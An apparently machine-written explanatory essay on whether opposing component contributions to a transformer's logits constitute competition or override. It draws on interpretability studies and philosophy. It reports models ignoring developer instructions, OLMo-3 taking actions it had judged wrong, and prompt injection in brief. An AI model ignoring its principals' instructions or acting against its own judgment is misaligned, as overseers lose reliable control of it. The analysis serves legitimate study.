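# Do opposed contributions to a transformer's logits amount to competition?

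## How a transformer adds component outputs into one next-token distribution

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. A program picks one according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete.

Hundreds or thousands of components contribute to each prediction a transformer makes, and one may raise the score of "California" while another lowers it. Researchers often describe this as competition, especially when a model ignores an instruction and gives a habitual answer. Others reply that no component loses to another, because all their contributions are added together to produce one set of probabilities.

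### From text to the residual stream

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector (a list of numbers), called its embedding. Training sets these numbers, along with all the others in the model, by gradually adjusting them over a huge body of text so that the tokens that really came next get higher probabilities.

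Each position in the text carries a running vector, which starts as the embedding of the token at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream, and its account is now the usual one among people who study how these models work internally. Each layer of the model reads the stream, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. At any depth, the stream is the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. The stream does no processing of its own. Its vector has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

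Two kinds of component add vectors to the stream. The first is the attention head, which moves information between positions. When the model predicts the token that follows a prompt, a head computes a weight for the last position and for each earlier one, and the weights add up to one. It then reads a vector from each of these positions, averages the vectors according to the weights, multiplies the average by a learned matrix and adds the product to the stream at the last position. A head that puts most of its weight on the words "Golden Gate Bridge" can therefore carry information about the bridge to the last position, where the model predicts the next token.

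The second kind is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream's vector at that position by a matrix, applies a simple curved function to each resulting number, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result to the stream. Without the curved function, the two matrix multiplications would be equivalent to one.

Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so none of them receives the others' outputs. The MLP layer after them receives those outputs, as do all later layers. The outputs of all components add up at the end, but an early output may also change what a later component computes.

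### From the final vector to probabilities

After the last layer, the residual stream at the last position holds one vector, the sum of the embedding and every component's output. Three operations turn this vector into probabilities.

The first is normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size. The older version, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned rescaling and shift. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that more recent models such as Llama 2 use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. In both versions the divisor depends on the whole vector, so if every component's output doubled, normalisation would undo the doubling.

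The unembedding matrix, $W_U$, holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The model then multiplies the normalised stream by each token's vector, number by number, and adds up the products to get that token's logit, or raw score. If the stream had only two numbers, (3, 1), and the vector for "California" were (2, −1), the logit of "California" would be 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. Logits can be negative, and they do not add up to a fixed total.

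Softmax, the last operation, makes probabilities out of them. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of token $y$, and the sum in the denominator runs over the entire vocabulary. The resulting probabilities are positive and add up to one. They depend only on differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit changes nothing, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. For any two tokens $a$ and $b$, the ratio of their probabilities is $e^{z_a - z_b}$, so a logit lead of one makes a token about 2.7 times as probable as the other, and a lead of five makes it about 148 times as probable.

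Put together, the three operations give the formula that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, use for Llama 2, an open model from Meta:

$$\text{next-token distribution} = \text{Softmax}\Big(W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}\big(\textstyle\sum_i r_i\big)\Big)$$

Each $r_i$ is the vector that one part of the model adds to the stream at the last position. In Llama 2 7B, the sum has 1,057 terms: one embedding, 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers) and 32 MLP layers.

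Because multiplication by a matrix distributes over a sum, $W_U$ can act on the terms one at a time. Take the divisor from the normalisation step, call it $s$, and hold it at the value it had in this run. With RMSNorm, and with the learned rescaling folded into the token's unembedding vector $u_y$, the logit becomes

$$z_y = \sum_i \frac{u_y \cdot r_i}{s}$$

Each term is one component's contribution to the logit of token $y$, called its vote. The split is exact only for the run that supplied $s$, and it leaves out a component's effects through later components. The embedding also has a vote. Elhage and colleagues found that the direct path from a token's embedding to the logits often encodes which word follows which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

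The plain sum has been standard for years, but some of the newest large models change it. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) objects that the plain sum gives every layer's output the same weight, and proposes learned weights instead. At each point where the model reads the stream, it computes a weight for every earlier output, and the weights add up to one. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (Su, 2026) describes how Kimi K3, a model of 93 layers, uses a version that needs fewer resources. It groups the layers into eight blocks, adds outputs plainly within each block, and weights only the block totals and the embedding. The model does one more weighted read just before the logits. In this design, unlike in the plain sum, giving more weight to one block leaves less for the others.

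*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model that instead keeps several residual streams in parallel and mixes them at every layer, with weights that depend partly on the input. The final state is still a weighted sum of everything the layers wrote. In both designs the mixing weights are never negative, so mixing can change how much a component's output counts but cannot turn a push towards "California" into a push away from it. Each component's contribution to the logits can still be read, but only after working out the weights.

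### An invented example

Wang and colleagues told Llama 2 to answer truthfully in a single word, but never to say a certain forbidden word. Then they gave it an unfinished sentence such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". When the forbidden word is "California", the model cannot follow both instructions.

The following numbers are invented, not taken from Llama 2. The vocabulary has only three tokens, each a state, and all but two of the model's components are grouped in one row. The recalling head reads from the words about the bridge and raises the logit for "California" by 4. The suppressing head reads from the forbidden word in the instruction and lowers that logit by 5. The remaining components, including the embedding, add a little to the logits for all three states.

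| | California | Nevada | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling head | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Suppressing head | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything else | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Logit (total) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability | 9% | 67% | 24% |

Softmax gives the last row. The powers of e are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 11.11, so the largest probability is 7.39 / 11.11, or about 67%. The most probable answer is "Nevada", which is false but allowed.

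The logit difference between "California" and "Nevada" is −2. The recalling head contributes +4, the suppressing head −5 and everything else −1. The two heads' contributions are opposed because they push this difference in opposite directions. The recalling head multiplies the ratio of the probability of "California" to that of "Nevada" by about 55, and the suppressing head divides it by about 148.

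Researchers test what a component does by changing its output and observing how the prediction changes. In ablation, they replace the output with zeros or with its average over many other prompts. In patching, they replace it with the output the same component produced in a different run, usually on a prompt that differs in a single respect. Zeros are the crudest choice because they may give later layers a kind of input that never occurred in training.

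Ablating the suppressing head in the example, by setting its output to zero, changes the logits to (5, 2, 1). The probability of "California" rises to about 94%, while "Nevada" falls to 5% and "Florida" to 2% (the rounded figures add up to 101%). "Nevada" loses 62 percentage points, even though the ablated head contributed nothing to its logit, because the probabilities must add up to one and that of "California" rose. Ablating the recalling head instead changes the logits to (−4, 2, 1), which leaves "California" with about 0.2%.

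For patching, suppose we run the model a second time with "Florida" as the forbidden word, and the suppressing head now writes (0, 0, −5). Pasting that output into the first run gives logits of (5, 2, −4), so "California" gets 95% and "Florida" almost disappears. The patched head still suppresses a word, but the wrong one for this prompt. Patching can therefore show which part of the head's behaviour depends on the instruction, whereas ablation shows what happens without the head.

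This arithmetic changes one term and holds the others fixed. Wang and colleagues do the same in their experiments and call it first-order patching. Ordinary patching lets the change propagate through the model, so every later component reads the altered stream and may write something different. In a real model, the two procedures can give different results for the same head, so a reported effect is hard to interpret without knowing which procedure produced it.

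One way to describe the example is that two heads compete. One raises the logit for "California" by 4, the other lowers it by 5, and the second wins. This description is common in the field, and a 2024 study of how models handle facts and counterfactuals is titled *Competition of Mechanisms*. It also fits the ablations, since removing either head moves the result in the direction the other pushes.

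On the second description, the model is one function that takes the prompt and outputs one distribution of 9%, 67% and 24%. The +4 and the −5 are terms in a sum, like salary and rent in a household budget, and neither defeats the other. The 94% for "California" comes from a calculation that the intact model did not perform, so the suppressing head had no 94% answer to override.

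## The argument that a model has no controller to be overridden

Talk of overriding usually starts from a familiar failure, in which a model receives a clear instruction and does something else. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, built a simple version of it. A user tells the model to answer every question with "USA". A run of questions follows, each answered "EU", apparently by the model itself. Finally, the user asks a new question for the model to answer.

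Camassa and Shiller wrote the contrary answers into the conversation themselves and varied their number from 1 to 50. They tested 13 models on 16 instructions, though three of the instructions were follow-ups that only three models received. Some instructions dictated the exact answer, such as "USA". Others set a task, such as translating each question into Russian when all the earlier turns had translated into French.

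With fixed answers, the models' average compliance ranged from 1% (Qwen3 235B) to 99% (Llama 3.3 70B), with a mean of 27%. With tasks, the mean was 43% and no model exceeded 70%. On the fixed answers, four models fell to 50% compliance or below after a single contrary turn, while Llama 3.3 70B still complied 95% of the time after fifty. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 87% of trials when the instructed sentence agreed with its training (one was "The earth is round") and in 6% when the sentence conflicted with it.

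Camassa and Shiller call this "induction override". They attribute the gap between fixed answers and tasks to competition between circuits that copy earlier tokens and circuits that represent the task. That explanation comes from other people's work on model internals, since their own experiments measured only outputs. In the main runs, the model always gave its most probable answer, which scored 1 or 0. A model that assigned 51% to "EU" and 49% to "USA" would therefore score the same as one that assigned them 99% and 1%, so a compliance rate near zero could hide a strong effect of the instruction on the probabilities.

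### Weakness of will

Some writers call such failures akrasia, or weakness of will, a term from moral philosophy for doing one thing while judging that another would be better. Aristotle discussed akrasia at length, and Yang (2025), in *The Seeds of Scheming*, applies the term to language models that give a correct answer in one setting and contradict it in another.

Yang's test has 132 questions. A model answers a plain question, such as what the capital of France is, and then answers it in three other forms: reworded, after about 250 tokens of filler, and with a temptation attached, such as a remark that many people say it's London. Llama 3.1 8B kept at least 99% of its correct answers through the rewording and the filler, but only 83% to 88% under temptation. Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o-mini kept 94% or more. Yang admits that the test is too easy and "way too simplistic".

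*Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the idea more of a mechanism. It describes willpower as a struggle between a planning module and a set of older instincts. Training might give an AI instinct-like shortcuts first and a planner later. For a while the planner would do worse than the shortcuts at most things, so the system would learn to rely on the shortcuts, and some of that reliance could persist after it stopped being useful. Such an AI would be weak-willed in roughly the way people are.

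Some evidence suggests a gap between what a model judges and what it does. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) reports that OLMo-3, an open model, took the action it had judged wrong in about one in five scenarios, within a set screened on the model's own actions. Removing the pressure from the same scenarios lowered the rate by about ten percentage points, although the uncertainty range for that drop reaches zero on one of two calculations. A smaller excess of about five points appeared in the model's probabilities before it picked any token, so random sampling cannot explain it.

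Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, doubts that evidence of this sort is enough. A model may state a conclusion and then, when asked about its evidence, reply that the evidence does not justify the conclusion, only because the two prompts differ. Yang's slips are open to this objection. "Paris" is the likely answer to one prompt and "London" has become a little more likely after another, but the model may never have held both in a single state. For akrasia, Agolli wants the agent to reason from the belief and act on it, while its judgment that the evidence does not justify the belief governs how it reports and qualifies that belief. The OLMo-3 result comes closer, but it too compares answers to two questions.

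### The argument

A broader objection is that a transformer contains nothing that could be weak-willed or overridden. Nobody seems to have published it in full, so the version below is a reconstruction.

Its first step does appear in print. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned about prompt injection, the trick of hiding instructions in text that a model is supposed to treat as data. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* contrasts databases, which can keep commands apart from data, with language models, for which "there is only ever 'next token'". Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, approaches the matter from neuroscience. Seol argues that transformers repeat one kind of block where the brain has many distinct structures, and lists executive control among the jobs that this design suits badly. The proposed remedy is a separate executive gate, modelled on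 the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Neither source goes on to deny that overrides happen. Someone who did could argue as follows:

1. A model computes one conditional distribution over the next token, given the text so far.
2. It does so by adding up its components' contributions.
3. A sum gives no term authority over the others.
4. An override needs a controller that some other influence defeats.

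So there is no override.

The conclusion does not quite follow, even if all four premises are true. The premises about addition exclude only a controller among the terms of the final sum. To exclude one from the whole model, the argument needs the further assumption that a controller could only be one of those terms. Most of the argument's problems come from this assumption.

### One distribution

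A model does compute one distribution. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) analyses the case where a prompt $x$ contains two incompatible instructions, say a developer's instruction to answer in English and a user's request for French. The probability of a three-token answer is then:

$$P(y_1, y_2, y_3 \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\; P(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\; P(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

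Here $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are the tokens of the answer, in order. Both instructions are inside $x$, and the formula has no separate distributions for the English and French instructions.

But this is true of anything that takes in a situation and does one thing at a time. A driver approaching a fork has some probability of going left and some of going right, and the two add up to one however much the driver hesitates. If that ruled out an override, nobody could ever act on habit against an intention, because brains also produce one movement at a time.

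We can't infer anything about a model's inner structure from the fact that it computes one conditional distribution. A program could have one part that obeys the instruction, another part that copies the previous answer, and a scheduler that counts the turns and switches from the first part to the second after the fifth turn. This program also computes one conditional distribution, but its scheduler is a controller, and a bug that let the copying part write its answer too early would override the scheduler.

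The MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple II, is a real example of a system with a controller, its instruction decoder. Seol cites it because Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to it in 2017. In simulation, they removed single transistors and found some whose loss stopped the game Donkey Kong but not another game. Those transistors turned out to do generic jobs that one game happened to need. Mapping the flow of information between transistors did not recover the decoder, although the chip has only about 3,510 of them and engineers know every connection. So the usual methods can miss a controller, and a part whose removal stops one behaviour need not control that behaviour.

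The formula for an answer's probability is also a product, because the model computes a new distribution for each token, conditional on what it has already written. This matters for models that reason in writing before they answer. Hermes-4 70B complied in 2% of Camassa and Shiller's fixed-answer trials without reasoning and in 68% with it, so the written reasoning affects the answer. In one of the traces they print, with eight contrary turns, the model reasons that the earlier "EU" answers were mistakes and that the response should be "USA", but it then answers "EU".

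In another trace from the same model, the instruction was to translate into Russian, but after much wavering the reasoning settles on French, on the grounds that the examples show what the user must have wanted. That is hard to call an override, since the model's text reinterprets the request and the answer then agrees with the reinterpretation. In the "USA" trace, by contrast, the model has already written a commitment when it computes the distribution that departs from it. Camassa and Shiller present the traces as illustrations and don't count how often each kind occurs. One case is enough for the logical point, though, because a model can compute a single distribution for each token and still have a conflict between tokens.

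### Addition comes last

The second premise describes the step from the final residual stream to the logits. Most of the computation happens before that, and much of it is not addition.

Attention is the clearest case. A head scores each position in the text and applies a softmax to the scores to get its attention weights.

Suppose an attention head gives the instruction a score of 2 and each contrary turn a score of 1 (the scores are invented, and the rest of the text gets negligible weight). With $N$ contrary turns, the weight on the instruction is $e^2/(e^2 + Ne) = e/(e+N)$. That is 73% after one contrary turn, 48% after three, 25% after eight and 5% after fifty. The instruction's score never changes, but its share of the weight shrinks as contrary turns are added, so the head carries less of the instruction to the position where the model makes its prediction.

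The same head contributes one vector to the logits, which may favour "EU". The share of attention that the instruction lost is not a term in the sum. Someone who inspected only the final sum could correctly report no opposition in it, even though the instruction had lost a contest for attention weight several layers earlier. Whether this happened in Camassa and Shiller's models is unknown, since they did not look at attention.

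The nonlinear functions inside MLP layers allow other effects. A common one, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Take a unit that computes $\max(0, a + b - 1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are signals that two earlier components wrote into the stream. If only one signal is present, at strength 1, the output is 0. If both are present at that strength, the output is 1. Their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects, which cannot happen in plain addition. Or take $\max(0, a - 5g)$, with $a$ never above 5. Whenever $g$ reaches 1, this unit outputs 0, whatever the value of $a$. The component that wrote $g$ has switched off part of the model, though it may add nothing directly to any token's logit.

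In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) looked for interactions of this kind in how models handle instructions. They used the OLMo-2 models, which are open and have versions from before and after instruction training. The tasks paired the same query with different instructions. Given an adjective, the model had to state its comparative or its antonym; given an animal, it had to state its typical colour or whether it can fly.

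The method was patching. They ran the model on the full prompt and saved the residual stream at the last token of the instruction, at a chosen layer. Then they ran it on the query with a meaningless filler token in place of the instruction, and pasted the saved vector in at that token. If this raised the correct answer's rank in the model's output, the vector must have carried some information from the instruction.

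Vectors from some layers helped a little. Vectors from two layers together, such as layers 3 and 7 for the question about flying, helped more than their separate effects added up. In symbols, with $f$ for the size of the effect:

$$f(x_i \cup x_j) \ge f(x_i) + f(x_j)$$

A statistical test supported the inequality for every model and task. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call such vectors superadditive.

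Two effects that merely add in the logits can look superadditive on the main measure, which was one divided by the answer's rank. That measure barely changes when the answer climbs from 100th to 50th place, but rises by 0.5 when it climbs from second to first. However, at least for the 7B models (those with about 7 billion learned numbers), the same pattern also appeared in the logits, where this objection doesn't apply.

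Bigoulaeva and colleagues also tried to find out what instruction vectors do. For a given input, they replaced each nonlinear function in the model with its local linear approximation, which turns the model into a sum of paths from single tokens to the logits. They kept the paths that followed each head's strongest attention and ranked the right answer highly, then noted which heads lay on them. The active heads were almost the same for every instruction in the earliest layers but differed between tasks in later layers. They conclude that instruction vectors act as "circuit selectors", meaning that a vector formed early determines which later parts of the model carry the answer.

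They did this tracing only on models with about 1 billion parameters. It also involved no intervention, so it shows only that different heads are active after different instructions. The patching results make it reasonable to infer that the vector selects which heads are active, but the tracing doesn't establish this.

These paths do add up for any single input, as a defender of the argument can point out, and this is why vote-counting works. But changing the instruction changes which paths matter and how much they contribute. The sum is a good record of what each component wrote in one run, but it doesn't show why the component wrote it.

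### What sets the terms

The third premise is true of the final sum. The terms can be added in any order, and no term can alter another. In the invented example, neither the recalling head's +4 nor the suppressing head's −5 has priority over the other, and "California" ranks below "Nevada" only because its total is lower.

Salary and rent are both entries in a household budget, but whoever chose the flat determined the rent. Similarly, a component can contribute little or nothing directly to the logits and still determine how large the other contributions are, as the one that wrote $g$ does. If that counts as authority, many components of a transformer could have it, and only an investigation of the earlier layers can establish whether any do in a given case. Some of the newest designs also have it at the last step. Kimi K3, for example, computes a weight for each block of layers just before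 the logits, and these weights affect every contribution at once.

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between the system message, where a developer puts instructions, and the user's message. They wrote 41 pairs of constraints that no single answer can satisfy, such as replying in JSON and replying in plain prose, and used a program to check which constraint each answer met. They gave eight models each constraint alone, then each pair split between the system and user messages, in both arrangements, and then each pair together in the user's message.

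Every model met the constraints more than 94% of the time when they were given alone. When the constraints conflicted, the share of answers that followed the system message ranged from 10% to 96% across models. Putting both constraints in one message gives a baseline for measuring the effect of the system message. Gemma-4-31B did 45 percentage points better than this baseline when the constraint came from the system message. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that followed the system message only 10% of the time, did 29 points worse.

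Balp-Straffon and colleagues then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal vectors of Llama 3.1 8B. The best probe used the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and predicted which side would win with 97% balanced accuracy, which weights both outcomes equally. A classifier given only a description of the prompt, such as which constraints it contained and in what style, reached 80%.

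They also tried steering, which means changing the stream to see whether the answers change. On four of the conflicts, they added a fixed vector at layer 12, the average of the four conflicts' probe directions. Leaving out garbled answers, compliance with the system message rose from 13.2% to 53.0%. When they instead added the direction that best separated the two outcomes on the same conflicts, compliance was only 15.6%, and the model produced refusals and repetition.

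The probe alone gives little reason to think that the readable signal is a controller, because a signal can predict what a system does without controlling it, as a fuel gauge predicts when a car will stop. Agolli distinguishes information that someone could recover by examining a system's states from information that shapes what the system does, and the probe establishes only the first kind. Balp-Straffon and colleagues themselves remark that a model that sometimes follows one side and sometimes the other must differ inside between the two cases, so finding the difference is no surprise.

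Steering is stronger evidence. For the conflicts over lists (bulleted or numbered) and greetings ("Hello" or "Greetings"), the added vector raised compliance above 65% whichever of the two constraints the system message contained. A vector that merely favoured numbered lists could not do that. But for JSON and verb tense, it worked in only one of the two arrangements and left compliance at the floor in the other, as a bias towards one format or tense would. So for some conflicts, a direction at layer 12 seems to affect whose instruction the later layers carry out. The model may make little use of this direction without large added vectors, and the evidence comes from only one model and four conflicts.

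Even if the direction is a controller, the study contains no case of it being overridden. Balp-Straffon and colleagues write that arbitration can be readable "even when it loses at the output layer". But they trained the probe on the outcomes, so when the user's side wins, a correct probe outputs "user", and a probe that outputs "system" is wrong. The probe therefore cannot detect a selection that the answer did not follow. To find one, researchers would need a signal defined separately from the outcome, such as one that marks which instruction came from the developer and should prevail. They would then have to look for cases where the signal is present, later components read it, and the answer follows the user anyway.

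Agolli describes a suitable pair of tests, which neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. Here, that would mean changing the signal while holding the rest of the computation fixed, then changing the rest while holding the signal fixed. If each can vary without the other, they are separate mechanisms, and one could override the other.

### Override without a controller

The fourth premise fails on an ordinary understanding of the word. A team can lose a tug-of-war without any controller on the field, and an instruction can lose in much the same way when a model would have followed it alone but something else in the prompt prevents this. Llama 3.1 8B fits this description. It complied more than 94% of the time when a constraint stood alone, but followed the system message 10% of the time when constraints conflicted. Camassa and Shiller's data are less complete because even their shortest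 test included one contrary turn.

Weakness of will does not require a defeated controller either. In the Astral Codex Ten essay, the planner is one side of the struggle. The whole system has learned a policy that allocates decisions between the planner and the instincts, and this policy may be working exactly as training shaped it when the planner loses.

Someone who accepts the argument might reply that the behavioural definition lets in too much. If a user writes "Answer in English" and later "Actually, make it French", the second message stops the model from following the first, but nobody would call that an override, because the user just changed the request. In the disputed cases, the instruction the model didn't follow was supposed to take precedence. Developers' instructions take precedence over users' by convention. OpenAI, for example, has written this convention into its Model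 Spec, and the model need not contain a copy of it.

This reply seems right to me, but it doesn't help the argument. If the standard for an override is a human convention, then an instruction can be overridden by that standard in any system, even one that only adds.

The other possible reply is to insist on the strict meaning of "override", as when a pilot overrides an autopilot. The premise that overriding requires a controller is then true by definition, but the conclusion is only that no component of the final sum overrides a controller in that sum. That is compatible with everything Camassa and Shiller measured.

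### No central controller, no override, no competition

The argument supports these conclusions to very different degrees. It does establish that in a plain transformer no contribution has priority over another in the final sum. A failure to follow an instruction is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a part of the model tried to enforce the instruction and lost. Describing such a failure as weakness of will requires further evidence.

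A model may well have no central controller, but the evidence for that has to come from the earlier layers. Bigoulaeva and colleagues' instruction vectors seem to select what later layers do, and they work from several layers at once, which suggests selection without a single centre. Anthropic's persona selection model proposes that talking to an AI assistant is like talking to a character in a story that the model generates. It leaves open whether the model has sources of agency besides that character. Adding up contributions to the logits cannot settle this, because a source of agency outside the character could affect the answer through what other components write.

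The argument shows only that no override occurs in the strict sense, and only within the sum for one token. Hermes-4 70B's written reasoning usually does what a controller does, since it changes the answer in most trials. In the trace that ends in "EU", the reasoning had selected "USA". Anyone who counts written reasoning as a controller should count this as an override, even in the strict sense.

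The lack of a controller does not imply that there is no competition. That would follow only if things competed only when something was in charge of them, which is false of most competitions. Tokens compete for probability without a controller, and so do positions in the text for a head's attention, because one can gain only what the others lose. Whether components also compete depends on what the word means, and researchers use it in at least four senses.

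## What counts as competition, and between what

Tokens compete in every transformer, because one token can gain probability only if others lose it. They would compete even in a model with a single component, so this competition is not evidence about how components relate to one another.

Two contributions are opposed when they push the same logit difference in opposite directions. In the invented Golden Gate example, the recalling head contributes +4 to the difference between "California" and "Nevada", and the suppressing head contributes −5. Neither head contributes to the difference between "Nevada" and "Florida", so they are not opposed on that pair. Components that are opposed on one pair of tokens can also push in the same direction on another.

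Two processes are rivals if each would produce its own answer alone and they hinder each other when both run. A process here usually means several components working in sequence. Camassa and Shiller's explanation is of this kind, with copying circuits and task circuits as the rivals. Such a claim about how the model works inside is much stronger than the claim that some contributions to its logits have opposite signs.

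Conflicting demands are instructions or goals that no single answer can satisfy, such as the requests for JSON and for plain prose in Balp-Straffon and colleagues' study. The conflict would exist even if nobody ran the model. A model that completely ignored the system message would still face conflicting demands, but it might have no rival processes, because no part of it would begin producing the answer the developer asked for. Rival processes can also occur without conflicting demands. When a model completes "The capital of Australia is", one process might recall "Canberra" while another promotes "Sydney".

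An election can have all four. Candidates compete, since one can gain vote share only if the others lose it. Voters disagree, and in a two-way race each ballot moves the margin by one vote toward one candidate or the other. The campaigns may hinder each other, for instance when one buys the advertising slots the other needs. The public may demand both lower taxes and better-funded schools, which perhaps no winner can deliver together.

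The final sum in a transformer is like a ballot count, which is not itself a struggle between the candidates. A ballot for one candidate does not weaken a ballot for the other, and clerks count the ballots the same way whether the election was bitter or friendly. Someone who watched only the count would learn how many people voted each way, but not whether either campaign had hindered the other. Unlike a ballot, a component can add to or subtract from many logits at once, by any amount. Later components also read what earlier ones wrote, like voters who see early results before they vote.

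### Plato's archer and the Stoic reply

In *The Republic*, Plato considers a man who is thirsty and yet unwilling to drink. Plato argues that one thing cannot act in contrary ways at the same time, with the same part of itself and towards the same object. When an archer pushes and pulls a bow at once, for example, one hand pushes and the other pulls. Plato concludes that the thirst and the refusal must come from different parts of the soul, and that the part that refuses is reason.

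Inferring two mechanisms from two opposed contributions is much like Plato's argument that the soul has parts. For the final sum, the inference is safe but yields little, because the +4 and the −5 do come from different terms, but we already knew the terms. Plato needs to show more, that the sources are lasting parts of the soul with their own characters. His example of the archer doesn't support this, because the archer's hands work against each other to serve one aim, and the bow would not bend if either hand let go.

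In the *Laws*, Plato instead compares each person to a puppet of the gods, with affections as cords that pull it in opposite directions. This requires only two cords, not separate parts of the puppet. But the speaker then says everyone should hold on to the golden cord of reason and pull with it against the others, and a puppet that could do that would no longer just go where the cords took it.

The Stoics denied that passion and reason are separate parts of the soul. Plutarch reports their view in *On Moral Virtue* in order to attack it. They held that passion is reason itself, turned wholly about, and that a person who feels torn between the two is switching from one to the other too fast to notice.

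Plutarch answers that nobody experiences such a change. A lover who argues himself out of his love does not stop loving while he argues, and when he gives in he still sees his mistake. Plutarch concedes that a single faculty of reason can waver between two opinions about what is best. But when it settles on one, the other disappears without pain. Aristotle, Democritus and Chrysippus (himself a leading Stoic) all gave up old doctrines without distress. A desire that loses to reason, however, persists and continues to resist. This continued resistance is Plutarch's best evidence for two parties.

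In *Reason as Form, Emotion as Matter*, Machek uses Plutarch's essay to ask what a theory must overcome to prove that reason and emotion are substantially different sources of motivation. One obstacle is that a single faculty of reason that switched sides quickly enough would produce the same wavering as two opposed sources.

This obstacle disappears for a single token in a transformer, because all the contributions are present together in the final sum. Opposed contributions there cannot be one process changing sides. Across many tokens, the Stoic picture is possible. When Hermes-4 70B wavered between Russian and French in its written reasoning, one process reading a steadily longer text could have produced all the wavering.

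### Kant on opposition without contradiction

Kant asked what opposition itself is, in a 1763 essay on negative magnitudes. Its first section, which Walford and Meerbote (2014) translate as *Elucidation of the concept of negative magnitudes in general*, says that two things are opposed when one cancels what the other posits. In logical opposition, someone affirms and denies the same thing, for example that a body is moving and, in the same sense, not moving. Nothing could fit that description. In real opposition, both descriptions are true. One force drives a body one way, an equal force drives it the other way, and the result is rest, which is a perfectly possible state. (Philosophers of physics still dispute whether the two forces are real or only their resultant is.)

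Opposed forces need not cancel to zero. *Kant's Philosophical Use of Mathematics* (Brann, 2026) adapts Kant's case of a ship sailing from Portugal to Brazil. The wind alone would carry the ship 12 miles in a day, but a current holds it back by 5, so it travels 7.

Kant uses the minus sign to mark a quantity's direction, not its absence. McRobert (2004) stresses in *Kant on Negative Quantities, Real Opposition and Inertia* that Kant's negative quantities are positive in themselves. A debt is as real as a credit, and which one gets the minus sign is partly a matter of convenience. Likewise, the suppressing head's −5 is as much an effect as the recalling head's +4, and the signs would swap if we measured "Nevada" minus "California".

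Fugate (2016), in *Kant and Leibniz on negative Magnitudes*, reads Kant's account as three statements about two causes, A and B, in the same thing:

1. If A is present without B, it produces its effect, a.
2. If B is present without A, it produces its effect, b.
3. If both are present, neither a nor b occurs.

Fugate adds that the effects contradict each other although the causes do not. Two winds can blow at once, one that would carry a ship 4 miles west and another that would carry it 3 miles east, but the ship cannot finish in both places. Conflicting demands have the same structure. A prompt can request both JSON and plain prose without contradicting itself, but no answer can satisfy both requests.

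Kant also distinguishes cancellation from absence. In Brann's version of one of his examples, a person owes 100 dollars and is owed 100 dollars. Their net worth is zero, like that of someone with no money and no debts, but they have a creditor to pay and a debtor to collect from. A logit difference of zero can likewise come from contributions of +4 and −4 or from no contributions at all, and softmax gives the same probabilities either way. If two heads in one layer wrote exactly opposite vectors, even the later layers would receive the same stream as if neither head had written anything.

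### Lewin on the strength of a conflict

The psychologist Kurt Lewin defined conflict as a situation where forces of about equal strength push a person in opposite directions at the same time. The encyclopedia article *Field Theory* explains that by a force he meant the direction and strength of a tendency to change. One example in his *Field Theory in Social Science* is a child who wants a swan in the water but fears the waves. The fear fades faster with distance from the waves than the attraction does, so at some distance the two are equal, and children waver around that point.

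On Lewin's definition, +4 against −5 is a conflict and +4 against −0.1 is not. Kant's account doesn't require the opposing forces to be similar in strength, since the wind and the current oppose each other however weak the current is. Lewin's restriction selects the cases where a small change could reverse the result, which are often the ones that interest researchers, but it doesn't distinguish a conflict from a sum that happens to come out near zero.

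Lewin did see that the resultant leaves out how strong the opposing forces are. Two equal opposing forces give a resultant of zero whether both are weak or both are strong, so a person's position should be the same in either case, but emotional tension grows with the strength of the forces. Lewin also cites experiments in which decisions took longer when the opposing forces were closer to equal, when the choice mattered more, and when the options were both unpleasant rather than both pleasant.

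A plain transformer has no equivalent of decision time within a single token. It performs the same operations whether the contributions to a logit are +4 and −4 or two zeros. A delay could appear only over many tokens, for example if a model wrote longer reasoning when its instructions conflicted. Hard questions also lengthen reasoning, so researchers would need to compare prompts of similar difficulty with and without the conflict.

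### Is a spam filter in conflict?

A simple spam filter gives each word a weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in ordinary mail, and adds up the weights of the words in a message. Suppose a message contains only two weighted words, "prize" at +3 and "meeting" at −2. The total is +1, which the usual formula (softmax with two options) turns into a 73% probability of spam. Without "meeting" the probability would be 95%, and without "prize" it would be 12%.

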